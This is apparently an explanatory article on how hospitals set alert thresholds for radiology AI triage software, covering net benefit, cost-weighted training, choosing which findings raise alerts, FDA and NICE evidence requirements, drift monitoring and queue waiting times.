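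Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, for a calibrated model, the AUC is equivalent to an average of the harm from errors over many thresholds, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUC can therefore mean judging them by different cost ratios. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC. They consider it a sound measure of how well a model separates diseased from healthy patients, but they think no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

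### What an embolism alert is worth

Before rounding, the embolism software described earlier produces 28.2 true alerts and 48.5 false ones per 1,000 scans. Its net benefit per 1,000 scans is

28.2 − 48.5 × C/B,

which is positive only while a false alert costs less than about 0.58 of a true alert's gain. The corresponding threshold is 37%, the same as the positive predictive value. If a false alert costs a tenth of a true alert's gain, the software does as much good as 23 true alerts with no false ones. If it costs seven tenths, the hospital should switch the software off.

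Klontzas and colleagues conclude that deploying this software would not be advisable, citing its positive predictive value and two summary measures, including the F1 score (the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity). None of these measures accounts for how much harm each error does, so a hospital where most alerts are false may still be right to use the software. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues review, F1 is the only one that fails both of their requirements, because a model can raise its expected F1 by reporting incorrect risks and F1 does not weigh errors by the harm they do.

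*Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Ammari, Orfali Camez and colleagues, 2024) reports real figures for similar software, which was run on routine scans of 3,047 patients at Gustave Roussy, a French cancer centre. Of its 104 alerts, 36 were true and 68 were false, so the break-even cost ratio was 36/68, or 0.53. This is slightly lower than in the textbook example because only about 1.2% of the patients had a clot, against 3% in the example, although the software's specificity was higher, at 97.7% against 95%. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (Miao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports positive predictive values from 10% to 83% in other studies, which correspond to break-even ratios from 0.11 to 4.9.

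Ammari and colleagues had also tested an earlier version of the software on nearly the same patients. It raised 233 alerts, of which 39 were true. The revised version raised 126 fewer false alerts and three fewer true ones. It missed one clot and could not process two patients who, judging by the totals, also had clots. If all three count as losses, the revision is an improvement when a false alert does more than 1/42 as much harm as a true alert does good. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because the developers revised the software after seeing how the old version performed on these patients. Some of the study's authors worked for the manufacturer, Avicenna.AI.

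The figure of 0.58 also depends on what a true alert changes. If a radiologist would have found the clot anyway, the alert can only speed up treatment. Ammari and colleagues noted no clots that the centre's radiologists had missed, but they found an average delay of about eight hours between the scan and its interpretation, and five of 32 patients had already left the hospital. *When Cancer Clots* cites retrospective studies at other hospitals in which radiologists overlooked 50% to 79% of incidental clots, and a prospective study in which their sensitivity rose from 80% to 96% after a hospital introduced AI triage.

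If radiologists find 80% of clots without help, and the software detects the clots they miss as reliably as the ones they find, only 5.6 of its 28.2 true alerts point to a clot that would otherwise be missed. If finding those clots is the only benefit, the break-even ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.12. Even that benefit is uncertain. Miao and colleagues discuss a study of more than 13,000 scans in which only 10% of patients with AI-detected clots had symptoms, so some may not have needed treatment. A false alert takes up the radiologist's time and can also harm the patient if it leads to blood thinners for someone prone to bleeding.

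### The case for leaving costs out of training

The argument for using costs only after training has two premises. One is that anyone who knows a patient's true risk can make the best decision by comparing it with t, as the derivation above shows. The other is that ordinary training recovers the true risk.

Most classification models are trained to minimise the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For an image with label y and predicted risk p, it is

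−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If a share q of the images that look alike are positive and the model gives each a predicted risk of p, their average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of the labels, so statisticians call it likelihood training. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted risk approaches the true one. Hospitals with alert thresholds of 2% and 20% can then use the same model, and neither has to retrain it if the cost of a false alert changes. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that the log loss is a weighted average of the harm from errors over every possible cost ratio. Likelihood training therefore takes into account all cost ratios rather than one in particular.

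The premise about thresholds is fairly secure as long as each decision is independent. But if a hospital has only ten CT slots a day, an alert for one patient may take a slot from another, so the best cut-off depends on who else is waiting. The premise about training is weaker and can fail in three ways.

A model may be too simple to represent the true risks. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which risk rises slowly with a measurement and then steeply. Logistic regression can fit only one straight line on the log-odds scale, so training it to maximise likelihood produces a compromise that fits neither part well. A line fitted to the part near the decision threshold would predict risk poorly elsewhere but give better decisions. Net benefit was 0.036 for the compromise and 0.063 for the best possible decisions. Deep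 networks for images are far more flexible, so this failure is less likely to affect them.

Even a flexible network can only estimate risks roughly if it has seen few clots. Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold a doctor should use when the predicted risks may be off by a known amount. Suppose t is 5% and the predicted risk is 4%. If the true risk is higher than predicted, the doctor may wrongly withhold a treatment whose benefit to a patient with the disease is 19 times its harm to a patient without it. Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss, which differs from t when benefit and harm are this unequal. In real data on brain injuries, they found cases where the adjusted threshold gave better decisions.

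A change in prevalence also makes the predicted risks wrong, but it is the easiest of the three problems to correct. If the prevalence was π₀ in the training data and is π in the hospital, then

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose a developer trained the embolism model on data in which half the patients had a clot, and the prevalence in the hospital is 3%. A predicted risk of 80% means odds of 4. Multiplying by 0.03/0.97 gives odds of 0.12, or a risk of 11%. Equivalently, a hospital with a threshold of 10% could leave the scores alone and raise an alert only above 78%. If it set the cut-off at 10% without correcting the scores, it would get alerts for patients whose true risk was about 0.3%.

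Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the correction assumes disease looks the same in both places and differs only in how common it is. This assumption would fail if the pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains were used in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. The hospital would then need to recalibrate the model by fitting a new curve that converts scores into risks, using its own scans. Recalibration still would not help the model tell untreated patients from healthy ones.

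Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that a patient's predicted risk only needs to be on the same side of the threshold as the true risk. If the threshold is 10%, it makes no difference whether a patient with a predicted risk of 60% really has a risk of 40%. To show how much recalibration could achieve, Millard and colleagues suggest plotting the model's decision curve alongside the highest net benefit that any recalibration of the same scores could reach. If the two curves are close together, only a better model will help.

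### Class weighting

The case for putting costs into the loss usually begins with how unequal they are. *Risk-Calibrated Learning (2026)*, for example, objects that developers of medical imaging models optimise overall scores such as accuracy or AUC, although a missed diagnosis can be fatal and a false alarm usually isn't. The simplest response is class weighting, which multiplies the loss for every diseased patient by a weight w:

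−w y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For images with a true risk q, the best score becomes wq/(wq + 1 − q) instead of q. This score exceeds 0.5 exactly when q exceeds 1/(1 + w). A developer who sets w to B/C can therefore leave the cut-off at 0.5 and, in theory, get the same alerts as from an ordinary model with threshold t.

The scores no longer represent risks, however. With a weight of 99, a true risk of 1% becomes a score of 50%, 3% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 92%. A radiologist who read these scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk. If the model has learned the weighted scores accurately, the true risk can be recovered from a score p and the weight w as p/(p + w(1 − p)).

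Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misaligned by Design* that weighting also makes the model learn less. With a weight of 99, the ideal scores for true risks of 20% and 60% are 96% and 99%, so the model gains little by learning to tell such patients apart. Under the ordinary loss, the ideal scores are 20% and 60%, and confusing the two groups substantially increases the loss. Weighting does increase the reward for telling very low risks apart, so it could in principle help a hospital with a very low threshold.

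They tested this on a public collection of chest X-rays. In one set of runs they trained a deep network with a weight of 99 on one finding, and in another they trained it without weights and then converted its outputs with the formula above. They repeated both methods five times for each finding and compared them by the weighted loss, which the weighted network had been trained to minimise. They also calculated a utility score, which gives credit for each correct classification and 99 times as much credit for the emphasised finding.

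| Finding | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Using the weights after training rather than during it lowered the average loss for all four findings, with a 7% reduction for pneumonia. The utility score, which is closer to what a hospital cares about, improved for pneumonia and pneumothorax and didn't change for the other two. The gains are modest, and for each run the researchers reported the best result on the test images at any stage of training, which makes both methods look better than they would in use. Autor and colleagues also tested the unweighted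 network without converting its outputs, and its weighted loss was significantly worse than the weighted network's. Training normally and keeping the default cut-off of 0.5 is therefore the worst of the three options, so a developer who leaves costs out of training has to apply them afterwards.

In large networks, the loss weights may also gradually lose their effect during training. A 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton found that this happens if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once every example is on the correct side, its loss is close to zero whatever its weight.

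*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives every example its own misclassification cost. In one test, several people checked photographs of turkeys in barns for injuries, and mistakes on photographs they all agreed about cost more than mistakes on disputed ones. A network that misclassified 4.8% of the photographs incurred only 2.3% of the total possible cost, so most of its errors were on disputed photographs. Kang and Mussmann also tried using the costs in training, for example by weighting the loss or showing the network the costly examples more often, but the benefits were inconsistent across photographs, text and medical records. Basing costs on agreement would also be risky in radiology, where experts can disagree about a small cancer even when it is the most harmful one to miss.

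Other losses reward a balance between sensitivity and specificity. *C²LUE (2026)*, a model for ultrasound, adds a term to the ordinary loss based on the geometric mean of the two. Actual sensitivity changes only when a diseased patient's score crosses the cut-off, so it provides no gradient for training between crossings. The term therefore uses predicted probabilities, and a diseased patient with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true positive. When sensitivity is low, diseased patients have more influence on training. This can prevent a model from ignoring a rare disease, but like the Youden index, the term does not account for one type of error being more harmful than the other. A sensitivity and specificity of 90% each give a higher geometric mean than 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity, even if missed disease is far more harmful than a false alarm.

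### Partial AUC and reward tables

A partial-AUC loss concentrates on the alert thresholds a hospital might use. An ordinary AUC loss takes every pair of one diseased and one healthy patient and adds a penalty if the healthy patient scores higher or nearly as high. With the partial version, if the hospital will tolerate alerts for at most 5% of healthy patients, the training procedure scores a batch of images and compares the diseased patients with only the highest-scoring 5% of healthy patients. It selects that 5% again after each update to the model. With 30 diseased and 970 healthy patients, this reduces the number of pairs from 29,100 to about 1,450.

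On the two invented models, this measure correctly ranks model B higher when the harm of a false alert is a tenth of the benefit of a true one. But Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for the measure in decision theory. The same limit on false alerts can imply very different ratios of harm to benefit, depending on the prevalence and the model's sensitivity. A limit of 5% might be too strict for a dangerous disease in a high-risk clinic and far too loose in screening. Because the loss depends only on the order of the scores, the developer must also recalibrate them before anyone can read them as risks.

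Reward tables can express more than a single cost ratio. Experts assign a number to every combination of true diagnosis and model answer, so they can penalise mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole more than mistaking it for another skin cancer. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. In reinforcement learning, the model picks an answer, receives the reward from the table and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

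In an invented example, the reward is 5 for correctly identifying a melanoma, −10 for calling it a mole, 1 for correctly identifying a mole and −1 for calling it a melanoma. If a patient has a 20% chance of melanoma and an 80% chance of a mole, the expected reward is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 for answering "melanoma" and −0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2 for answering "mole". The model should therefore answer "melanoma", even though a mole is four times as likely.

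This calculation needs only the probabilities and the table, so a developer can also apply the table to the outputs of an ordinary model. A study can show that reinforcement learning adds a benefit only by comparing it with an ordinary model used this way. Higher sensitivity for melanoma is not enough, because lowering the threshold would also raise sensitivity. The table is valuable with either method, since experts have to state how bad each error is to fill it in.

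### Training on net benefit directly

If net benefit is what matters, the obvious step is to train on it. The difficulty is that a small change in the model's parameters usually doesn't move any patient across the threshold. Net benefit then stays exactly the same, and the training procedure cannot tell which direction is an improvement. Gorgels and colleagues' solution is Smooth Net Benefit, which replaces the yes-or-no alert with a gradual one:

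(1/N) × Σ σ(k(p − t)) × (y − (1 − y) × t/(1 − t)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k sets how steeply it rises. A patient exactly at the threshold counts as half an alert. The procedure starts with an ordinary model from likelihood training, because the new objective provides little training signal for patients far from the threshold. It then trains that model on Smooth Net Benefit with k at 1, then 4, then 10, which brings the curve closer to a hard threshold. It keeps the version with the highest actual net benefit.

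Even at the last stage, the approximation is inaccurate for low thresholds. With t at 10% and k at 10, a patient with a predicted risk of zero still counts as 27% of an alert.

Gorgels and colleagues, in a test published in September 2026, used 44 datasets, each with a threshold equal to the prevalence and, where the classes were unbalanced, a second threshold equal to one minus the prevalence. They excluded combinations of dataset and threshold in which the methods could not differ, which left 59 of 72. They divided net benefit by prevalence, so that a perfect model would score 1, and compared three kinds of model: logistic regression, the simplest; additive models, which allow a separate curve for each variable; and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

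| Model | Likelihood training | Smooth Net Benefit | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 | 0.0096 (−0.0001 to 0.0193) |
| Additive models | 0.5921 | 0.5625 | −0.0296 (−0.0721 to 0.0129) |
| XGBoost (three variants) | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 | −0.0022 to −0.0010 |

Only logistic regression improved, and the confidence interval for its gain just includes zero. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, with ordinary training for both, raised the score by 0.108, about eleven times as much as changing the objective did. Logistic regression tended to gain more from the new objective on datasets where XGBoost had a larger advantage over it, which fits the explanation that the objective helps a model that is too simple for the data.

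Smaller training sets did not strengthen the case for Smooth Net Benefit. When the researchers cut the training sets to a few hundred cases or somewhat more, logistic regression scored 0.5542 with likelihood training and 0.5505 with Smooth Net Benefit. On data from the Framingham heart study (3,781 people, with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%), Smooth Net Benefit gave a slightly lower average than likelihood training for every kind of model.

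All of these datasets were tables of numbers and categories. The closest imaging evidence is the chest X-ray test by Autor and colleagues, who used a different cost-based loss but also found no advantage in training on costs. Image networks are closer in flexibility to XGBoost than to logistic regression, so there is little reason to expect a large gain from Smooth Net Benefit in radiology. A small network designed to run on a portable scanner might be an exception.

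Costs can also guide the choice between models without entering the loss. *Beyond validation loss (2026)* describes a device that films fresh blood in a capillary tube and looks for moving Loa loa worms, a parasite. If the blood clots before filming, the worms can't move, so a second model checks for clotting. The researchers changed only the measure that guided the automatic search for training settings. They compared the AUC across videos, which matched the training, with the AUC across patients, which matched the clinical decision, and concluded that measures tailored to the clinic improve clinical performance. A radiology developer could similarly train several networks with the ordinary loss, recalibrate each one and keep the one with the highest net benefit at the hospital's threshold. Of the two invented embolism models, this procedure would choose B for a hospital that puts the cost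 of a false alert at a tenth of a true alert's gain, and A for one that puts it at a fiftieth.

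## Choosing which findings raise an alert in a given hospital

The threshold calculation so far assumes a model that detects one disease. Much commercial software detects many, so someone has to decide which findings should raise an alert. In November 2026 the FDA cleared triage software for nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Hall's *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026). They include a perforated bowel, which needs emergency treatment, and a fractured coccyx (tailbone), which is painful but rarely an emergency. Two months earlier, the same maker had obtained clearance for ten findings, including appendicitis and stones in the ureter, according to Hall's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026).

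A finding may not be worth an interruption even if a model detects it very accurately. Whether an alert changes the patient's care depends on both the hospital and the model.

### One model at two hospitals

In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) showed radiologists in Denmark and Kenya a working prototype that marked findings on chest X-rays and sorted the queue. On one X-ray, the prototype correctly found a pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. A senior Danish radiologist pointed out that all three could be much better than a week before, in which case the X-ray was only a check on treatment and was not urgent.

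Suppose two hospitals each take 1,000 chest X-rays, and at each of them the same model finds 20 pneumothoraces and raises 50 false alerts. One hospital has a busy emergency department, where 18 of the 20 are news to the doctors. The other follows up lung patients, and its doctors already know about 18 of the 20. Assume that an alert about a known pneumothorax wastes as much time as a false one, and that either costs a twentieth of what a new pneumothorax gains. The net gain, measured in new pneumothoraces, is

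18 − 52/20 = 15.4 at the emergency hospital, and 2 − 68/20 = −1.4 at the other.

The positive predictive value is 29% at both hospitals, but the one with the lung patients would do better to switch the alert off.

Hospitals also differ in what happens after an alert. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five sites that used a triage tool in the LungIMPACT trial, conducting 34 interviews. One department had 13 radiographers who could report X-rays and already offered same-day CT scans after an abnormal X-ray, so the tool seemed unlikely to bring diagnoses forward. A radiologist in another department said it lacked the capacity for same-day CT, and that scanning some patients sooner would delay others. These are staff opinions rather than measured effects, though they fit the trial's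 result.

### What radiologists would adjust

Zając and colleagues held 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists from seven clinical sites, five in Kenya and two in Denmark. The radiologists commented on drawings of the interface or used later versions of the prototype to choose X-rays from a queue, read them with and without the model, and change its settings. The researchers used the transcripts to identify four things to configure and ten ways the right configuration depends on local circumstances.

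| What to configure | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Type of clinic | Sorting the queue helps with 100 X-rays waiting, but not with five |
| Function | Radiologist's experience | Seniors want a check on their written reports, juniors a second opinion to learn from |
| Findings | Type of clinic | A trauma centre sees more collapsed lungs, a private clinic mostly normal X-rays and some pneumonia |
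| Findings | Radiologist's experience | Marks on obvious findings waste a senior's time |
| Findings | Patient | A finding may be news in an outpatient and familiar in an inpatient |
| Threshold | Medical definitions | Danish and Kenyan radiologists use "infiltration" and "consolidation" differently |
| Threshold | Radiologist's experience | Juniors should see only confident predictions |
| Threshold | Patient | Low for pneumothorax, higher for fibrosis (scarring) |
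| Threshold | Current workload | Lower on a Friday, before thin weekend staffing |
| Explanation | Appearance of the finding | A heat map for a large pneumothorax, a box for a fracture |

Most of these examples concern the benefit of a true alert or the harm from a false one. On a Friday, for instance, an unread X-ray may wait until Monday, so finding a dangerous one is more valuable than usual and justifies more false alerts. Money and legal risk also affect the choice. A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital expected its managers to want even small findings flagged, because private hospitals there face more lawsuits than public ones. The radiologist also expected this to irritate some of the radiologists who would have to check the alerts.

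Zając and colleagues recommend letting users choose the functions, findings, thresholds and style of explanation. Their sessions gave stronger evidence that users' needs differ than that radiologists can set thresholds well. Several radiologists called the threshold values arbitrary because they couldn't tell what changing them would do. The final prototype added an estimate of false alerts, but they still found the effect of a change hard to picture, and one wanted to test settings on real cases to see how many the model missed. The study also had few participants, recruited partly through the project's own contacts, and none used the model to treat patients.

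### 124 findings in Greater Manchester

Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester tried out settings on real cases before any alert reached a radiologist. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the alerts for Annalise.ai's chest X-ray software. The software can detect up to 124 findings, but "cancer" isn't one of them. It sorts the queue using only whether each finding is present or absent, and the hospital has to decide in advance which findings move an X-ray forward.

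The trusts ran the software in shadow mode, where it analysed live X-rays but staff couldn't see its output. It processed 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. This showed, without risk to patients, how often each finding would raise an alert. Shadow mode can't show how radiologists would respond to the alerts, and two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer. The researchers therefore ran the software on earlier X-rays from 1,282 patients with lung cancer in the regional cancer registry. Each patient had had an X-ray within six months of diagnosis, and the original report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up.

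For each finding, the researchers calculated a prevalence ratio, the share of cancer patients with the finding divided by the share of referred patients with it. If both groups are representative, Bayes' rule gives

risk of cancer with the finding = prevalence ratio × overall risk of cancer.

The study assumed that 1% of referred patients had a lung cancer detectable on X-ray. At that rate, a ratio of 5 means a 5% risk, or 19 patients without cancer for each one with it, so choosing findings with a ratio above 5 is much like setting an alert threshold of 5%.

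The ratio can be misleading. The cancer patients were 71.4 years old on average and the referred patients 59.5, so signs of an ageing skeleton, such as a curved spine or spinal arthritis, also had raised ratios. An alert for a curved spine would mostly pick out older people. Findings also overlap, so a finding with a very high ratio may add little to an existing list. For example, if the software finds a mass in 60 of 100 cancer patients and swollen lymph nodes in 30, of whom 28 also have a mass, adding swollen nodes to a list that already includes masses catches only two more cancers. The researchers built a spreadsheet that shows the effect of a combination of findings.

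Clinicians and the supplier first sorted the findings into three priority groups. Critical findings would raise an alert whether or not they suggested cancer, and standard findings would not raise one. The study compared three ways of choosing among the remaining 41 findings, which were in the "high" group. The shortest list has the 18 findings with a ratio above 5. The middle list has 32, chosen by a group of chest radiologists, reporting radiographers and respiratory physicians using the ratios and their own judgement. The longest list has all 41.

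| Findings selected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of referred X-rays flagged | Cancers flagged, of 138 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 125 | 1,365 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 132 | 2,855 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 134 | 5,100 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume the 138 cancers are 1% of the referred patients. Each trust took about 33 of these X-rays a day, so the three lists would flag roughly four, seven and twelve a day, respectively.

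### The price of one more cancer

Bramley and colleagues describe the list of 32 findings as the optimal combination of sensitivity and specificity. It raises an average of 22 false alerts for each cancer it flags, compared with about 11 for the list of 18, but the ratio is much higher for the findings added later. Moving from 18 findings to 32 flags about seven more cancers and adds 1,490 false alerts, or about 213 for each extra cancer. Moving from 32 to 41 flags about two more cancers and adds 2,245 false alerts, or more than 1,100 for each.

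Under the net-benefit rule, the list of 32 findings is better than the list of 18 only if the harm of a false alert is less than 1/213 of the benefit of flagging one more cancer. The full list of 41 is better than the list of 32 only if that harm is less than roughly 1/1,100 of the benefit. By choosing 32, the clinical group implicitly placed the ratio between these two figures. The paper doesn't state a ratio, so a hospital that wants to copy the list can't tell whether it agrees with the group's judgement.

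Each false alert plausibly does very little harm here, since radiologists would have read these X-rays anyway and the alert only changes when they read them. For the same reason, the benefit of a correct alert may be small. The harm also rises with the number of alerts, because prioritising an X-ray helps less when 38% of the queue also has priority.

The number of false alerts per extra cancer depends heavily on the assumed 1%. Bramley and colleagues checked assumptions from 0.5% to 2% and found that the specificity of the 32-finding list varied only from 78.7% to 79.9%. The number of extra false alerts also changes little, but the number of extra cancers halves at 0.5% and doubles at 2%. Going from 18 findings to 32 would therefore add about 430 false alerts per extra cancer at 0.5%, and about 105 at 2%.

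The sensitivities exclude cancers that were invisible on the X-ray, which may be up to a fifth of all lung cancers, and those that the original report had missed. The 95.9% is therefore the share of cancers flagged among those a human had already noticed, and does not measure whether the software would find what humans overlook. Nobody checked which referred patients really had cancer, so some of the "false" alerts may have been true. The researchers also chose the findings and measured their performance on the same data, which they acknowledge is calibration rather than independent validation. Some of the researchers worked for Annalise.ai or for Sectra, whose platform ran the software.

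The method is still useful despite these limitations, because it needs only a cancer registry and a few weeks of shadow mode, and the counts let a hospital see what it would gain from each addition to the list. But the published counts pool seven trusts, and a trust with an idle CT scanner might reasonably prefer a different list from a trust with a long waiting time.

### What makers of triage software have to prove

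In the United States, most triage software reaches the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation for this software, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires test results based on "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness". It also requires labelling that describes where the device may fail, and enough test cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases, to estimate performance in each. The software must not remove any case from the queue.

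The wording leaves room for a measure of patient benefit, but according to the FDA's page on software that prioritises images with lesions, such devices establish effective triage through high sensitivity and specificity, with an AUC above 95%. Time to notification, the speed measure in the Innolitics summary, ends when the software sends its message, which may be long before anyone opens the image. A model for a harmless finding could do well on all these measures. The requirements therefore mainly reward accuracy and speed, on the assumption that the finding is urgent and that somebody will act on the alert.

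Accuracy testing is still useful. In October 2025 the developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software, including triage tools, from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption, and the FDA refused it on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that over several years the agency had put every submission under one product code on hold, each time partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. The FDA also argued that skill in developing software for one use may not carry over to another, because the right patients, test data and reference standard all change.

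In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use, asks for evidence closer to patient benefit. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) found no relevant evidence for 10 of the 14 products it considered, and no studies of time to CT referral or diagnosis. NICE's committee doubted that accuracy measured in hospital patients would carry over to people referred by family doctors, who are less likely to have cancer and may have it at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see.

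In guidance last reviewed in February 2025, NICE recommends that the NHS should not use the software for clinical decisions until there is more evidence. Centres that already use it may continue, but only alongside a clinician and within a formal evaluation. The guidance covers the product in the Greater Manchester study. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays*, NICE asks for the number of CT referrals, time to diagnosis, cancers missed and stage at detection, among other outcomes. None of these is survival or quality of life, but the committee was willing to link them to long-term outcomes from other studies. The Manchester study measured none of the four, because nobody acted on the software's output.

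However, NICE doesn't license products, and the government can fund them without its recommendation. The Department of Health and Social Care committed its £20 million to chest X-ray AI while NICE's recommendation against routine use was still in place. NICE did recommend other imaging AI in October 2026, when it backed five tools that mark possible cancers on prostate MRI scans, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026).

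### Monitoring, updates and control of the threshold

A list of findings that suits a hospital at launch may not suit it two years later, because the model's performance can change over time. This is called drift, and it can happen without any change to the model, for example when the hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients. NICE noted in 2023 that all the chest X-ray software in clinical use had fixed algorithms, which don't learn from the hospital's own cases.

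The share of X-rays flagged is the easiest thing to monitor. Together, the Manchester trusts do about 1,600 X-rays a week on referral from family doctors. If the list of 32 findings continued to flag 21.6% of them on average, and only chance caused variation, the weekly figure would fall between about 19.6% and 23.6% in 19 weeks out of 20. A jump to 30% would be obvious within days, though it might have a harmless cause. The shadow run covered only June and July, and winter chest infections would probably raise the figure.

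A loss of sensitivity wouldn't be visible in the alert rate, however. Only 1% of patients have a detectable cancer, so if sensitivity fell from 96% to 90%, the share of patients flagged would fall by 0.06 percentage points, far less than the ordinary weekly variation. A single trust sees about 120 such cancers a year, so the number missed each year would rise from about five to twelve, and the trust might need a year or more to be confident that something had changed. Radiologists are unlikely to notice sooner from individual cases, because the true diagnosis is often unavailable when they look at the software's output. The FDA made a similar point when it refused the exemption, rejecting the petition's claim that users could readily detect harmful changes.

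A hospital can look for missed cancers by working backwards from diagnoses, as the Manchester researchers did when they built their cancer group. Once a year, it could take every new lung cancer in the registry, find the patient's earlier X-rays and count how many the software had flagged. Including X-rays that the radiologist reported as normal would also show whether the software finds cancers that people miss. In the meantime, the hospital can measure within weeks how many flagged X-rays a CT scan confirms as abnormal, as a share of those followed by a scan.

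This work has no settled standard. The FDA has asked the public which performance measures, data sources and methods to use after deployment, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In its evidence plan, NICE asks companies to explain how they will detect declining performance, including in particular patient groups, and whom they will tell. NICE also describes a pilot platform for imaging AI in two NHS networks that is to include monitoring of models in use.

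Updates can suddenly change how the software performs. In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. The plan may require the maker to notify users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Even an update that improves average accuracy can make a hospital's alert settings unsuitable. For example, if a new version detects faint nodules more readily, it may flag many more X-rays for the same 32 findings. The hospital can check for this by running the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and examining the X-rays on which they disagree.

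In Greater Manchester, the choice of findings goes through local safety approval under the NHS standard DCB0160 before the alerts go live. Letting each radiologist set a personal threshold, as Zając and colleagues suggest, would give up some of that control. This may be tolerable for marks on an image, because the setting mainly affects the person who chose it. But radiologists share the worklist, so one radiologist's lower threshold would move other radiologists' patients down the list. It is therefore better for the department to make any changes to the queue, including a lower threshold on Fridays, and to record their dates so that whoever monitors the alerts can tell a new setting from a failing model.

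## Reordering the reading queue and the time to diagnosis

An alert like the one planned in Greater Manchester moves one patient's X-ray ahead of others in the queue. Radiologists don't read any faster, so the other patients wait longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate how much time patients gain or lose, and trials show how much of the time saved in the queue leads to an earlier diagnosis.

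### Waiting times in a priority queue

Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them. The load r is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. W₀ is the average time left on the reading in progress when a new scan arrives, counting zero if the radiologist is free. In arrival order, a new scan waits for that reading to finish and then for the scans ahead of it. If the mean wait is W, the scans ahead take rW to read on average, so W = W₀ + rW, or

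W = W₀/(1 − r).

Now suppose software flags some scans and the radiologist reads those first, without breaking off a reading already under way. Let r_f be the load from flagged scans alone. A flagged scan waits only for the reading in progress and for other flagged scans, so its mean wait is

W₀/(1 − r_f).

An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and also for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. Its mean wait is

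W₀/((1 − r_f)(1 − r)).

Suppose reading times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes. A reading in progress then has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken. At a load of 80%, W₀ is 0.8 × 10, or 8 minutes. If one patient in ten has the disease and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it flags 18% of scans, half of them wrongly, and r_f is 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.144. The table gives mean waits in minutes.

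| Load | Everyone, in arrival order | Flagged | Not flagged | Diseased patients, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 40 | 9.3 | 47 | 13 |
| 95% | 190 | 11 | 229 | 33 |

At 80% load, the software cuts diseased patients' mean wait from 40 minutes to 13. Healthy patients wait 43 minutes instead of 40, and the mean for everyone is still 40. The diseased patients whom the software misses wait longest, at 47 minutes. At 30% load, the software saves diseased patients only about one minute, because there is hardly any queue to reorder.

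The alert threshold also affects waiting times. The next table keeps the load at 80% and compares the original threshold with a stricter and a looser one.

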